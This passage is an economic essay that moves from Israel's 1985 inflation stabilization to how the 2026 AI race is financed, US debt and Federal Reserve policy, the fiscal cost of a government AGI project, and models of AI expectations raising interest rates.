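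The government then devalued the shekel by 18.8 percent, on top of about 6 percent a few days earlier, and held it at 1,500 to the dollar. The planners chose the dollar as an anchor because Israelis already used it to judge prices day to day. Targeting the money supply would have been risky because nobody knew how many shekels people would want to hold once inflation stopped.

The government froze most prices and promised to keep the exchange rate fixed only if wages stayed under control. The Histadrut responded with strikes. On 15 July it signed an agreement with employers that suspended indexation for three months. Workers received a 14 percent raise as compensation for July's price rise of about 28 percent, another 12 percent in September, and three smaller raises early in 1986. Bruno thought the later raises were dangerous, but the unions wanted protection because the government had failed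 to keep earlier promises.

The United States gave Israel $750 million of emergency aid a year for two years, equal to between 3 and 3.5 percent of Israel's annual GDP. Israel's foreign reserves rose by about the same amount as the aid, so Bruno and Piterman regard the aid mainly as a cushion that made the fixed exchange rate believable.

Parliament also amended the Bank of Israel Law in 1985 to bar the bank from lending to the government to finance its spending, a change Israelis called the "no-printing" law. It resembled the limits that Austria and Hungary had placed on their new central banks in the 1920s. By 1984 new money was financing so little of the deficit that the ban probably did less to end this inflation than to prevent another. The government had borrowed heavily from the central bank between 1967 and 1972, when an economic boom hid the danger of doing so.

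### The results

Inflation fell from close to 500 percent a year to less than 20 percent within two months, according to Patinkin's *Israel's Stabilization Program of 1985, or Some Simple Truths of Monetary Theory* (1993). The inflation figures below come from Bruno and the others from the Bank of Israel.

| | 1984 | First half of 1985 | Second half of 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation (% per month) | 15.2 | 14.0 (January–July) | 2.6 (August–December) |
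| Budget deficit, with interest (% of GNP) | 16.4 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Unemployment (%) | 5.9 | 6.2 | 7.2 |

Unemployment rose by only about a percentage point, but between June and October 1985 real gross pay fell by 19 percent in business and 29 percent in the public sector. Part of that fall reflects how statisticians measured real wages during rapid inflation, and tax relief and later pay increases restored much of the loss. Borrowers also suffered, because banks were still charging almost 16 percent a month in August, when prices rose by 3.9 percent.

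As in the 1920s, the money supply grew quickly after prices stopped soaring, as people moved back into shekels. Between April and November 1985, central-bank money grew by 11 percent of GDP, while the government's other domestic debt fell by 7 percent.

Lower inflation also helped the budget, because taxes kept their value until people paid them. The public sector's deficit averaged only 1 percent of GNP from 1985 to 1988. But annual inflation stayed between 15 and 20 percent for several years, because wages rose faster than planned and the government devalued the currency again in January 1987. Inflation did not fall to a lower level until 1992, according to *Inflation and Disinflation by Steps in Israel*.

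### What caused the inflation?

Higher oil prices at most triggered Israel's inflation. Every oil importer faced them in 1973 and 1979, and Japan, which depended heavily on imported fuel, recovered within a few years. Israeli inflation was still accelerating in the early 1980s, when inflation elsewhere was falling.

Defence was the largest new burden on the budget, but its timing does not match the acceleration of inflation. Military spending peaked in the mid-1970s, when inflation was below 40 percent, and had fallen as a share of output by the time inflation passed 400 percent. Bruno argues that the war made the crisis worse but that it cannot explain how deep the crisis was or how long it lasted.

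He puts more blame on welfare and subsidies. Transfers to households rose from 5 percent of GNP in the early 1960s to 16 percent after 1973, and cheap loans to industry cost several percent more. Israel could have afforded any one of these items without the others. It ran a deficit because its governments refused to choose between welfare and defence spending that took a third of output.

Indexation does not explain the start of the inflation either, since Israel had linked wages to prices for decades while inflation was only 5 to 7 percent. It explains much better why inflation could keep accelerating while the deficit stayed fairly stable. Bruno called the deficit the "original sin" and indexation a way of living with it. That seems the best summary of the evidence, although it leaves open how much of the acceleration came from indexation and how much from people losing faith in the shekel.

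Indexation also helps explain why Israel tolerated inflation for so long. It protected most wages and savings, and governments kept exports profitable by devaluing the currency. The harm was less visible. GNP grew by only about 2 percent a year between 1973 and 1986. Banks and other financial firms hired staff to manage the inflation, and the public sector's share of employment rose from just over a fifth to almost 30 percent during the 1970s.

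### Agreement, and the part of defence

By 1985 the government had run out of alternatives. Foreign reserves were falling even though the trade balance had improved, and the package deals had shown that a freeze would not last without a budget cut. Both large parties were in the unity government, so they could share the blame. The Histadrut and the employers' association could bargain for most of the country's workers and firms, and had months of practice. In one newspaper's poll, support for the plan rose from 45 percent at the beginning of July to 64 percent a month later.

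American aid made agreement easier, and the Reagan administration attached conditions to it. The Heritage Foundation's *Aid to Israel* put total aid at about $1,000 per Israeli per year and warned that the conditions might not force large enough spending cuts. A country without such an ally would have had to cut spending further or risk losing its fixed exchange rate.

Defence contributed little to the first round of cuts. The Bank of Israel estimated that domestic military spending fell by just 3 percent in 1985. Defence contributed more in the following years. Israel had signed a peace treaty with Egypt, its strongest enemy, in 1979, and by mid-1985 it had withdrawn from most of Lebanon, which it had invaded in 1982. Bruno's figures show that public spending was lower by about 10 percent of GNP in 1985–88 than in the crisis years, and that defence and subsidies accounted for most of the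 fall. Strawczynski and Zeira (1999), in *Reducing the relative size of government in the Israeli economy after 1985*, consider lower defence spending crucial to the lasting change in budget policy.

Israelis still thought their survival was at stake. In a later report, the Bank of Israel attributed the defence burden to a continuing threat from Arab countries and warned that the army might only be running down stocks that it would have to rebuild. But the burden kept shrinking relative to the economy. Taxes, lower subsidies and American aid helped Israel halt inflation in 1985 without large defence cuts. Keeping the budget near balance would have been much harder if the arms race with Egypt had continued.

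## Who is paying for the AI race in 2026

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The government would race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as people (Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). President Trump seems to share the belief behind the proposal. When a reporter asked him in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

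Israel's leaders also believed that much depended on staying ahead of their rivals, and they paid for their weapons from the state budget. Companies and their investors have so far paid for most of the AI race.

### Would the winner take everything?

The argument for racing usually concerns artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which might follow soon after AGI. According to Katzke and Futerman, superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage only if that country's military power grew suddenly, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual gain. The gain would also have to let the country disable an opponent's nuclear weapons, since the threat of retaliation would otherwise still protect the opponent.

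Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should fear racing. A rival that shared them would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. Developers are also most likely to lose control of AI when its abilities grow very fast. And if the United States won and kept control, the few people in charge of the system might have too much power for democracy to survive.

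Other critics doubt how much a state would gain by winning the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute several assumptions behind the case for racing and argue that spies could make any lead short-lived. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks nuclear powers could find countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, but they don't treat this as settled. They suggest that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. They also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

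Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to ask when a country would pause out of self-interest. A simplified version of their model shows how much the answer depends on the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes everything. Suppose two equally capable countries can each race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe sets each country back by C. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later and can expect 1 − W/2. If a country that races alone always wins but, as in the paper, runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, it can expect 0.85 − 0.15C.

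When W is 1, a government does better by racing while its rival pauses than by keeping to a joint pause, unless C is above about 2.3, meaning that it thinks a catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as winning would be good. When W is 0.5, the threshold for C falls to about 0.7. But neither country would want to pause alone, because it would face the same risk of catastrophe from its rival's racing and would also lose the race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which both countries prefer restraint, but only if they can rely on each other.

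The full model also allows for unequal countries and for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, while uncertainty makes a pause possible in more cases. Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a pause are limited now but improving, because experts and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their 15 percent risk figure is based roughly on expert surveys, and a different figure would change every threshold.

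In this model, a country chooses whether to race but not how much to spend. The model therefore doesn't show that a country would strain its budget if it believed the prize was decisive. That is still an inference from earlier wars and arms races.

People who build AI have also changed their minds about the race. In 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority". The day before Trump's remark in Ireland, Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. Trump blamed such warnings on unnamed "negative forces".

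### Company money

Nine large technology companies spent about $600 billion on capital projects in the year to August 2026, according to *America's capital crunch* (Basu 2026). That is roughly 2 percent of US GDP. A comparison in *Beware the Costs of the Global Rearmament Boom* (Patterson 2026) implies that spending on AI infrastructure will reach about $1 trillion in 2026, or 3 percent of GDP. The two figures cover different periods and probably different companies. During the Korean War, US military spending rose by 9.1 percent of GDP, about three times the higher figure.

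The table also uses figures from Ma (2026), *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd ...*, and Gomes (2026), *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*. The Anthropic figure comes from *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026). Several amounts overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice.

| Item | Amount | Period |
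|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by nine technology companies | about $600 billion | Year to August 2026 |
| Their further commitments, not yet on balance sheets | about $3 trillion | Future years |
| Bonds sold by US companies with good credit, all industries | about $1.7 trillion | January to July 2026 |
| Nvidia's plans with financial firms for AI infrastructure | more than $500 billion | Planned |
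| Anthropic's first public share sale | about $81 billion | November 2026 |
| AI infrastructure worldwide, as Morgan Stanley projects it | nearly $3 trillion | Through 2028 |

For years the big technology companies paid for data centres almost entirely out of their own cash, but now they also borrow. Their bond sales were on course to roughly double in 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects debt to fund more than a third of their AI spending by 2027. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described much of this borrowing as "almost yield-agnostic", because companies expect such high returns from AI that they hardly care what interest they pay. Lenders have become a little more careful, and the credit-rating company S&P Global warned in July that the biggest builders of data centres were paying a higher premium over government bonds.

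The $3 trillion of commitments equals about five years of capital spending at the current rate. A company may have signed a long lease on an unbuilt data centre, or agreed to buy chips for delivery in two years. Accounting rules generally keep such commitments off the balance sheet until the building opens or the chips arrive, but the company usually has to pay even if demand for AI disappoints.

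Selling shares is safer for a company than borrowing, because shareholders have no right to get their money back. Anthropic's sale was the largest of its kind on record and valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. If AI profits disappoint, its shareholders will take the loss, but it is less clear who would lose on the borrowed money. Gomes estimates, using Morgan Stanley's figures, that about half of the $3 trillion will have to come from outside the companies, and argues that regulators do not know enough about which lenders are exposed. If those lenders lost money, a government might have to decide whether to rescue some of them.

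### What Washington pays for

The US government spends much less on AI directly than the nine technology companies do. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already promised the company. A month earlier the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Together these deals come to less than 2 percent of what the nine companies spent in a year. The government's total is hard to establish because the military also buys AI as part of weapons and secret programmes.

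The federal government also subsidizes the companies through the tax system. Under a law passed in 2025, they can deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. A profitable company that buys $100 million of chips can cut its federal tax bill by $21 million at once, instead of over about six years. The Treasury recovers most of the money later, when the company has less left to deduct, but it has to borrow more in the meantime.

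The largest proposed increase is in general defence spending. The White House has asked for a Pentagon budget of $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, which Patterson puts at 40 percent above previous budgets. The increase would be about $430 billion, equal to a fifth of the current federal deficit. Most of it would go to things other than AI, such as ships, missiles and pay.

Governments financed roughly two-thirds of recent increases in defence spending by running deficits, according to an April 2026 International Monetary Fund (IMF) study reported by Patterson. Three years after the average defence build-up began, the budget deficit was about 2.6 percentage points of GDP larger and public debt about 7 points higher.

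By contrast, higher revenue and cuts elsewhere covered nearly nine-tenths of Truman's build-up. Many voters today want more defence spending but not the taxes or cuts to fund it. In a British poll of June 2025, 49 percent favoured higher defence spending, but 57 percent opposed raising taxes for it and 53 percent opposed cutting other spending. In a French poll, 66 percent preferred to pay for defence with larger deficits. These answers fit Rockoff's argument that governments turn to other sources of money when taxes become politically difficult. But unless debt is already hard to manage, an extra 7 points is far from the situations in which governments have turned to printing money.

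### China, Europe and Japan

China's government plays a larger part in financing its AI industry, often as an investor or lender. In May 2024 it set up its third national chip fund, with capital of 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). The finance ministry is the largest shareholder, and the six biggest state-owned banks together supplied about a third of the capital. In January 2025 the chip fund helped create a separate AI fund of 60 billion yuan. The same month, the Bank of China, one of the six, promised to provide at least 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) to companies in the AI industry over five years.

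Local governments contribute too. Several cities give companies vouchers towards the cost of renting compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Many local governments are already heavily indebted, so they may struggle to keep up such subsidies.

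These sums are hard to compare with American ones. The chip fund's capital is less than a tenth of what the nine technology companies spent in a year, but the fund will invest it over many years and also aims to attract private money. A state bank's promise to lend is not government spending, although the state may have to cover the losses if borrowers default. China also has private spenders. Roussel and colleagues mention the technology company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion as it works towards superintelligence.

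Rendall and colleagues judge that China is not yet racing to superintelligence, and its emphasis on chips and ordinary industrial lending fits that view. China might also have the same emphasis if it wanted to race but first needed chips that the United States could not withhold.

The European Union announced a plan in February 2025 to raise €200 billion for AI, with €150 billion expected to come from companies and investors. Japan promised more than 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) of public support for chips and AI by the 2030 fiscal year. Borrowing has become more expensive for Japan, as interest rates on its longer-term government bonds reached record highs in May 2026.

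### The American budget

US federal debt passed $40 trillion in August 2026, after growing by $3 trillion in a year. The government owes about $32 trillion of this to outside investors, and the rest to its own accounts, such as the Social Security trust fund. The $32 trillion is about 100 percent of GDP, close to the 106 percent the country reached in 1946 after paying for the Second World War. The Congressional Budget Office expects debt to outside investors to reach 120 percent of GDP by 2036.

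The office projected in August that the deficit for the fiscal year that ended in September would be about $2.1 trillion. Interest made up more than $1 trillion of that and exceeded defence spending, according to Ma (2026), in *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh is actually managing U.S. debt costs not inflation*. The rest, the primary deficit, was roughly $1.1 trillion, or a little over 3 percent of GDP.

With a primary deficit of that size, the debt ratio rises by about 3 points a year if the interest rate equals the economic growth rate. Faster growth would slow the rise. The office's forecast of 120 percent is equivalent to a rise of about 2 points a year, but Ma warns that interest rates may soon exceed growth. After 1946, by contrast, the government ran primary surpluses.

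Higher interest rates reach the budget gradually, as old bonds fall due and are replaced with new ones. The Treasury had to refinance $9.7 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year. An extra percentage point of interest on that amount costs $97 billion a year, more than ten times the price of the government's stake in Intel.

### The bond market from July to December

Interest rates on US government debt rose after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February. The ten-year rate averaged 4.13 percent in February and 4.99 percent in September, according to Federal Reserve data posted in a reader's comment on *Is Kevin Warsh a Dove or a Hawk?* (Brooks, 2026).

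Much of the alarm followed the Fed's meeting on 29 July. Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice for Fed chairman, left interest rates unchanged and sounded fairly relaxed about inflation. Investors sold long-term bonds, which lowered their prices and so raised their yields, the return a buyer earns at the current price. According to Axios' *Fed's Warsh under pressure to clarify message* (2026), commentators complained that Warsh had promised stable prices without explaining how the Fed would achieve them. By 21 August long-term yields had reached their highest level since 2007.

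On 19 August the Treasury unexpectedly announced that it would buy back more of its long-term bonds. Buying these bonds raises their price and lowers their yield. It does not reduce the total debt, because the Treasury has to borrow the money, usually by selling other bonds or short-term bills. If it sells bills, it also has to refinance sooner. The Treasury also intervened to support the yen, so that Japan would not have to sell American bonds to defend its currency.

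The buyback lowered yields only briefly. Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, argued in *The New Treasury-Fed Accord Takes Shape* (2026) that it also did some harm by making investors fear that the government would cap yields. Some bought gold to protect themselves against a weaker dollar.

Warsh changed his tone on 28 August at the Fed's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He acknowledged that inflation had cooled a little but said the figures "do not tell me that underlying trends have meaningfully improved" (Rugaber 2026, *Fed Chair Warsh signals rate hikes may be needed*). He called the Fed's 2 percent inflation target firm and fixed, and said the Fed had to deliver stable prices with "no excuses" (Fox Business, *Warsh says Fed's main focus should be on prices*). The gap between 30-year and two-year yields fell almost to its level before the July meeting.

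On 16 September the Fed raised its main interest rate by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75 and 4 percent. It was the first increase in three years, and all 12 voting members supported it (Rogers 2026, *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*). Irwin (2026, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*) thought the decision might put Warsh at odds with Trump, who had long demanded lower rates.

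Then investors became worried about French government debt and moved money into American bonds, which lowered US yields. At its next meeting, on 28 October, the Fed left its rate unchanged even though inflation was rising again. Warsh gave little explanation and no hint about what the Fed would do next. By 1 November the ten-year yield was back below 5 percent.

The November inflation reports made another rate increase likely. After the first, on 10 November, Fed officials debated whether to raise rates by a quarter or a half point in December (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Hot US inflation report seals Federal Reserve rate increase*). On 25 November the government reported that the Fed's preferred measure, the price index for personal consumption expenditures, had risen 3.8 percent in the year to October, up from 3.6 percent in the year to September (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year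 high in October*). Markets expected a quarter-point rise at the meeting of 8–9 December and another in January. Christopher Waller, a Fed governor, had said he could support a half-point rise.

### Managing the debt or fighting inflation?

Brooks thinks the Fed and the Treasury have an informal agreement to keep government borrowing costs manageable. He argues that long-term yields, not inflation data, explain why Warsh kept changing his tone. Warsh sounded relaxed in July, stern after yields rose, and relaxed again after the French debt scare brought them down. At Jackson Hole, Warsh pointed to the share of goods and services whose prices were rising by more than 3 percent a year. Brooks calculated a monthly version of this measure and found it basically stable, so he does not believe it caused the change in tone.

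The simpler, official explanation is that the Fed raised rates to reduce inflation, which was well above 2 percent. Roytburg (2026), in *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike*, notes that inflation had been above the target for five years. CBS News' *Federal Reserve raises interest rates for the first time since 2023* (2026) also presented the increase as a response to inflation, driven mainly by energy prices.

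Brooks's forecast is a reason to be cautious about his theory. The day after the Jackson Hole speech, he wrote that investors were wrong to see it as a sign of coming rate increases, because Warsh only wanted to calm the bond market. The Fed raised its rate less than three weeks later, and Brooks then interpreted the increase as part of the same effort to calm the market. He may be right, but his theory is difficult to disprove if it can explain both an increase and the lack of one.

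The two motives also overlap, because a central bank that convinces lenders it will control inflation lowers long-term yields, which benefits the Treasury. The events of August and September fit both explanations. The October meeting is better evidence for Brooks, since the Fed waited despite rising inflation once its bond market problem had eased. If yields stay steady and the Fed raises rates anyway in December, concern about inflation will be the more convincing explanation.

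Even if Brooks is right, the situation in 2026 is at most an early form of fiscal dominance that affects the timing of the Fed's decisions. Between 1942 and 1951, the Fed created money to buy government bonds at fixed yields. In 2026, by contrast, it raised its own interest rate against the president's stated wishes, and the Treasury borrowed the money for its buybacks. Fiscal dominance would be clearer if the Fed bought large amounts of bonds while inflation was rising.

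L. Randall Wray, an economist who has long argued that governments with their own currencies cannot run out of money, rejects much of this debate. In the Levy Economics Institute's *Is the US Running Out of Time* (2026), he argues that the Fed sets bond yields and bond markets follow. If investors expected the Fed to hold its short-term rate steady, long-term yields would stay steady too, however large the deficit. He attributes the rise in yields in 2026 to investors correctly expecting the Fed to raise rates. He also thinks higher rates do little to reduce inflation and increase the deficit by adding to the government's interest bill.

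The peg of the 1940s partly supports Wray's argument. The Fed held yields down through a far larger surge in borrowing, but it lost control of the money supply. The summer of 2026 is harder for him to explain. Long-term yields jumped after Warsh sounded less likely to raise rates, and the gap between long and short yields narrowed after he sounded more likely to. Perhaps investors thought a delay would force larger increases later. A simpler explanation is that they wanted compensation for inflation and for the growing supply of government debt.

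### War, tariffs, deficits and data centres

The inflation of 2026 has four proposed causes. Wray attributes most of it to the war with Iran, which disrupted oil shipments. Tariffs make imported goods more expensive. Large federal deficits add to spending in an economy that grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter. Horsley (2026) reports in *Inflation is still hot, fueled in part by the AI boom* that AI investment is contributing to both that growth and higher prices.

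The October data allow a rough check on the oil explanation. Prices excluding food and energy rose by 3.3 percent over the year, only about half a point less than the total of 3.8 percent and still well above 2 percent. This comparison understates the effect of the war, because expensive fuel also raises the cost of flights, deliveries and manufactured goods. But inflation had been above target for more than four years before the war began, so the war cannot be the whole explanation.

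AI investment pushes up prices by competing with other businesses and households for resources. Gomes lists construction, semiconductors, electricity and skilled labour. He expects the pressure to ease later, as AI and new equipment make the economy more productive, and warns the Fed against raising rates every time data centres make something scarce. He recalls that the Fed largely resisted pressure to raise rates during the technology boom of the mid-1990s, and inflation stayed low. That example is encouraging, but in 2026 inflation was already well above target and government borrowing was much heavier than in the mid-1990s.

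Nobody has reliably measured how much each of these causes contributes to inflation, and they reinforce one another. Data centres need electricity when the war has made fuel more expensive, and tariffs raise the price of imported equipment. AI-driven inflation differs from the inflations of Germany or Nationalist China because companies are doing the spending, not the government. The Fed can discourage this spending by raising interest rates without leaving soldiers unpaid, although Bessent's remark suggests that AI companies may respond less than homebuyers.

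The AI race may already be making government borrowing more expensive. Ed Yardeni, a Wall Street economist whom Ma cites, argues that investors have been so eager to buy AI companies' bonds that the companies have not had to offer much extra interest, while the Treasury has had to offer higher yields to attract enough buyers. In the past year private foreign investors bought more American corporate bonds than Treasury debt, which supports his argument. But deficits, the oil price and the strong economy raised yields at the same time, and he does not measure how much of the increase came from AI.

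Suppose, as a guess, that AI borrowing caused a quarter of the increase in the ten-year yield between February and September, or about 0.2 percentage points, and that the Treasury paid that much more on all the debt it refinanced in a year. The extra interest would be about $20 billion a year, or 1 percent of the deficit. Once the Treasury had refinanced the whole $32 trillion of debt, the cost would be nearly $70 billion a year. AI investment also raises growth and tax revenue, which could easily offset this. If the boom collapsed, the government would lose that revenue, but it might borrow more cheaply for a while. Fears of a collapse already helped to bring yields down in the autumn.

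## What a government-funded AI race would cost

The best-known American estimate of what a government-run AI project could cost bases its budgets on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI, puts peak annual spending on the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of GDP, or about $122 billion in the economy of 2025, and on Apollo at 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion. Berg and Ho calculate that three years of spending at the Apollo rate would buy enough chips to train a model with roughly 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

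Private spending has since passed that scale. In *Hyperscalers Now Competing With US Treasury for Capital*, Richmond (2026) reports that Alphabet and Amazon alone planned capital spending of $375 billion to $385 billion for 2026. Spending on a second Apollo would now be less than half of what the nine largest technology companies already spend in a year.

A government might gain more by pooling the chips that companies already own. Berg and Ho estimated that this would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, even without new power plants. But the owners would want compensation. Belfield thinks that nationalizing the leading companies would cost trillions at market prices, and that seizing them without payment would meet strong legal and political opposition (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024). Anthropic alone would cost about 5.5 percent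 of GDP at its value after its first day of trading.

Belfield therefore expects governments to partner with companies and to borrow their share of the cost instead of paying it from taxes. Governments borrowed heavily for the world wars and, to a lesser extent, for the financial crisis and the pandemic. For clean energy, US governments refused to borrow trillions and used limited public money to attract private investment. Belfield thinks AI looks more like clean energy, a long-term challenge with profits for investors. A government that believed in a winner-take-all race would probably see AI as more like a war.

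### Borrowing for five years

Suppose the US government borrows the whole cost of a five-year race. Under tax smoothing, the government would borrow almost as much. In Barro's example, it borrows 93 percent of the cost of a five-year surge in spending. Annual spending on the race might be 0.8 percent of GDP, which would match Apollo; 3 percent, which would match the higher estimate of private AI spending in 2026; or 10 percent, which would slightly exceed the Korean War build-up.

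The other inputs come from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. 'Grow' Its Way Out of Debt?*, a September 2026 podcast: debt of about 100 percent of GDP, a primary deficit of 2.6 percent, a real interest rate of 1.4 percent and growth of 2 percent. These figures imply debt of 120 percent of GDP after ten years without any AI programme, which matches the Congressional Budget Office's forecast. The last column of the table assumes that the real interest rate rises to two percentage points above growth and applies to the whole debt from the start.

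| Extra spending per year | Annual cost in 2026 | Debt after five years, at 2026 rates (% of GDP) | Debt after five years, at higher rates (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 110 | 124 |
| 0.8% of GDP | $256 billion | 114 | 128 |
| 3% of GDP | $960 billion | 125 | 140 |
| 10% of GDP | $3.2 trillion | 159 | 176 |

An Apollo-sized programme would add only 4 percentage points to the debt ratio, less than the existing deficit adds in two and a half years. Even the 3 percent programme would raise the ratio only about as much as the higher interest rate would without any programme. Only the largest programme would take the ratio far beyond its 1946 peak of 106 percent.

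The United States could also raise taxes. Truman used higher revenue and cuts elsewhere to pay for almost all of a build-up nearly as large as the biggest programme. If the government borrowed instead and the interest rate stayed two points above growth, it would later need about 1 percent of GDP a year in extra taxes or cuts to stop the added debt from growing relative to GDP. That would be a real burden, but it wouldn't require printing money.

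The larger risk is that the race lasts longer than planned. At 2026 interest rates, spending 10 percent of GDP a year for ten years would raise government debt to about 217 percent of GDP.

### What inflation would raise

Higher inflation would raise little revenue for the US government by eroding the value of cash. Notes and coins in circulation total roughly $2.4 trillion, or 7.5 percent of GDP. Bank reserves at the Fed don't count because the Fed pays interest on them. At 10 percent inflation, the government would collect 0.75 percent of GDP a year, or $240 billion, if people kept holding as much cash in real terms. But it already collects almost 0.3 percent at the 3.8 percent inflation of October 2026, so the gain would be less than half a percent of GDP.

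People would probably hold less cash. If their holdings responded to inflation as strongly as in the hyperinflations Benati studied, the government would collect only 0.46 percent of GDP in total, a gain of less than 0.2 percent of GDP. To raise 3 percent of GDP from cash, it would need inflation of about 40 percent a year if people didn't react, and more than 400 percent if they did. Estimates from hyperinflations are only a rough guide to a rich country with 10 percent inflation, but both calculations show how little cash the government can tax this way. It could enlarge this tax base by forcing banks to hold reserves without interest, a form of financial repression.

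Holders of fixed-rate debt would lose much more, at least at first. If they expected 3 percent inflation and prices rose by 10 percent, bonds that didn't mature that year would be worth 6.4 percent less in real terms than lenders expected. About $22 trillion of the $32 trillion debt would be in this group, so the loss would be about $1.4 trillion, or 4.4 percent of GDP. The government would gain less than that, because some of these bonds are indexed to prices and the Fed owns others.

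That one-time gain would pay for more than five years of an Apollo-sized programme but less than half a year of the largest one. The gain would also shrink as the Treasury refinanced old bonds at rates that allowed for the new inflation. Lustig (2026) notes that the Treasury relies increasingly on short-term bills, because investors now pay a smaller premium for the safety of longer bonds. Borrowing more in bills lets lenders adjust their rates for inflation sooner.

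After that, the government could easily end up worse off. One extra percentage point of interest on a debt equal to GDP costs 1 percent of GDP a year once the Treasury has refinanced the whole debt. If interest rates rise only as much as inflation, there is no lasting harm, because inflation erodes the debt at the same rate. But lenders who had just lost $1.4 trillion might also want compensation for the risk of losing more. If they asked for half a point more than the rise in inflation, the added interest would cancel the entire gain from currency, and a full point would cost more than another program the size of Apollo.

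Governments gained more from inflationary finance when the public held more cash, which inflation taxes, or when more savers couldn't move their money elsewhere. In 2026 the United States has a large debt, little non-interest-bearing money, and lenders who can sell its bonds within minutes.

### Could expecting AI raise interest rates?

Borrowing costs might rise before anyone builds transformative AI if investors expect it to arrive. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and that people who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save at all. In either case, people lend less and real interest rates rise.

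The simplest version of their argument is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience (including the chance that they won't live to enjoy their savings), g is the growth of consumption, and σ is how readily people shift consumption between years. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 1 percent gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent, which the paper uses to define transformative AI, gives 31 percent. A 1 percent annual risk of extinction adds about one percentage point.

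Chow and colleagues tested the link with growth by comparing real interest rates with professional forecasts from up to 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, and by about half a point on average. But expected growth explained a tenth or less of the changes in rates. Their evidence on extinction is necessarily indirect, such as a study from Malawi in which people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

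A government in a race would face higher interest rates before it collected more tax revenue, because rates rise as soon as investors expect faster growth, while revenue rises only when the growth arrives. On the average estimate, real rates would rise by about one percentage point if investors expected growth to rise by two, and the Treasury would pay the higher rate for as long as the race lasted.

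Even in theory, faster growth may not raise interest rates. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth can mean better goods as well as more of them. If a dollar will buy far better things in ten years, people may save more, and interest rates could fall. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates. Greater uncertainty could also break it, because it leads people to save in case things go badly. Neither possibility weakens their argument about extinction.

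*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) predicts much higher interest rates because it adds a race between households. In the model, AI takes over all human work on the day it is invented, and each household receives a share of the AI labour in proportion to its capital. Each household therefore tries to own more capital than the others before that day, but they all save equally hard, so none gets ahead. Anyone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up a chance at a larger share, so lenders demand a high interest rate.

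The answer depends on when households expect the invention. Maresca took one set of dates from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and another from the forecasting site Metaculus.

| | One-year real rate | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's dates, no competition | 3.05% | 7.21% |
| Cotra's dates, with competition | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus dates, no competition | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus dates, with competition | 16.34% | 12.47% |

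At a real interest rate of 10 percent and growth of 2 percent, a debt equal to GDP would rise by 8 percentage points of GDP a year even if the government balanced its primary budget. A government facing such rates would soon have to choose between severe austerity, default and printing money.

There are good reasons to doubt that a government would have to pay the extra interest Maresca's model predicts. In the model, households save about 80 percent of output, which Maresca calls extreme. They all start with equal wealth and share the same beliefs, although most real savers probably give little thought to when AI will take their jobs. Productivity growth jumps to 30 percent a year after the AI is invented. The result also depends on dividing the AI labour among households according to the capital they own, without counting their government bonds. If bonds counted too, lenders would give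 up nothing by holding them and would have no reason to demand extra interest.

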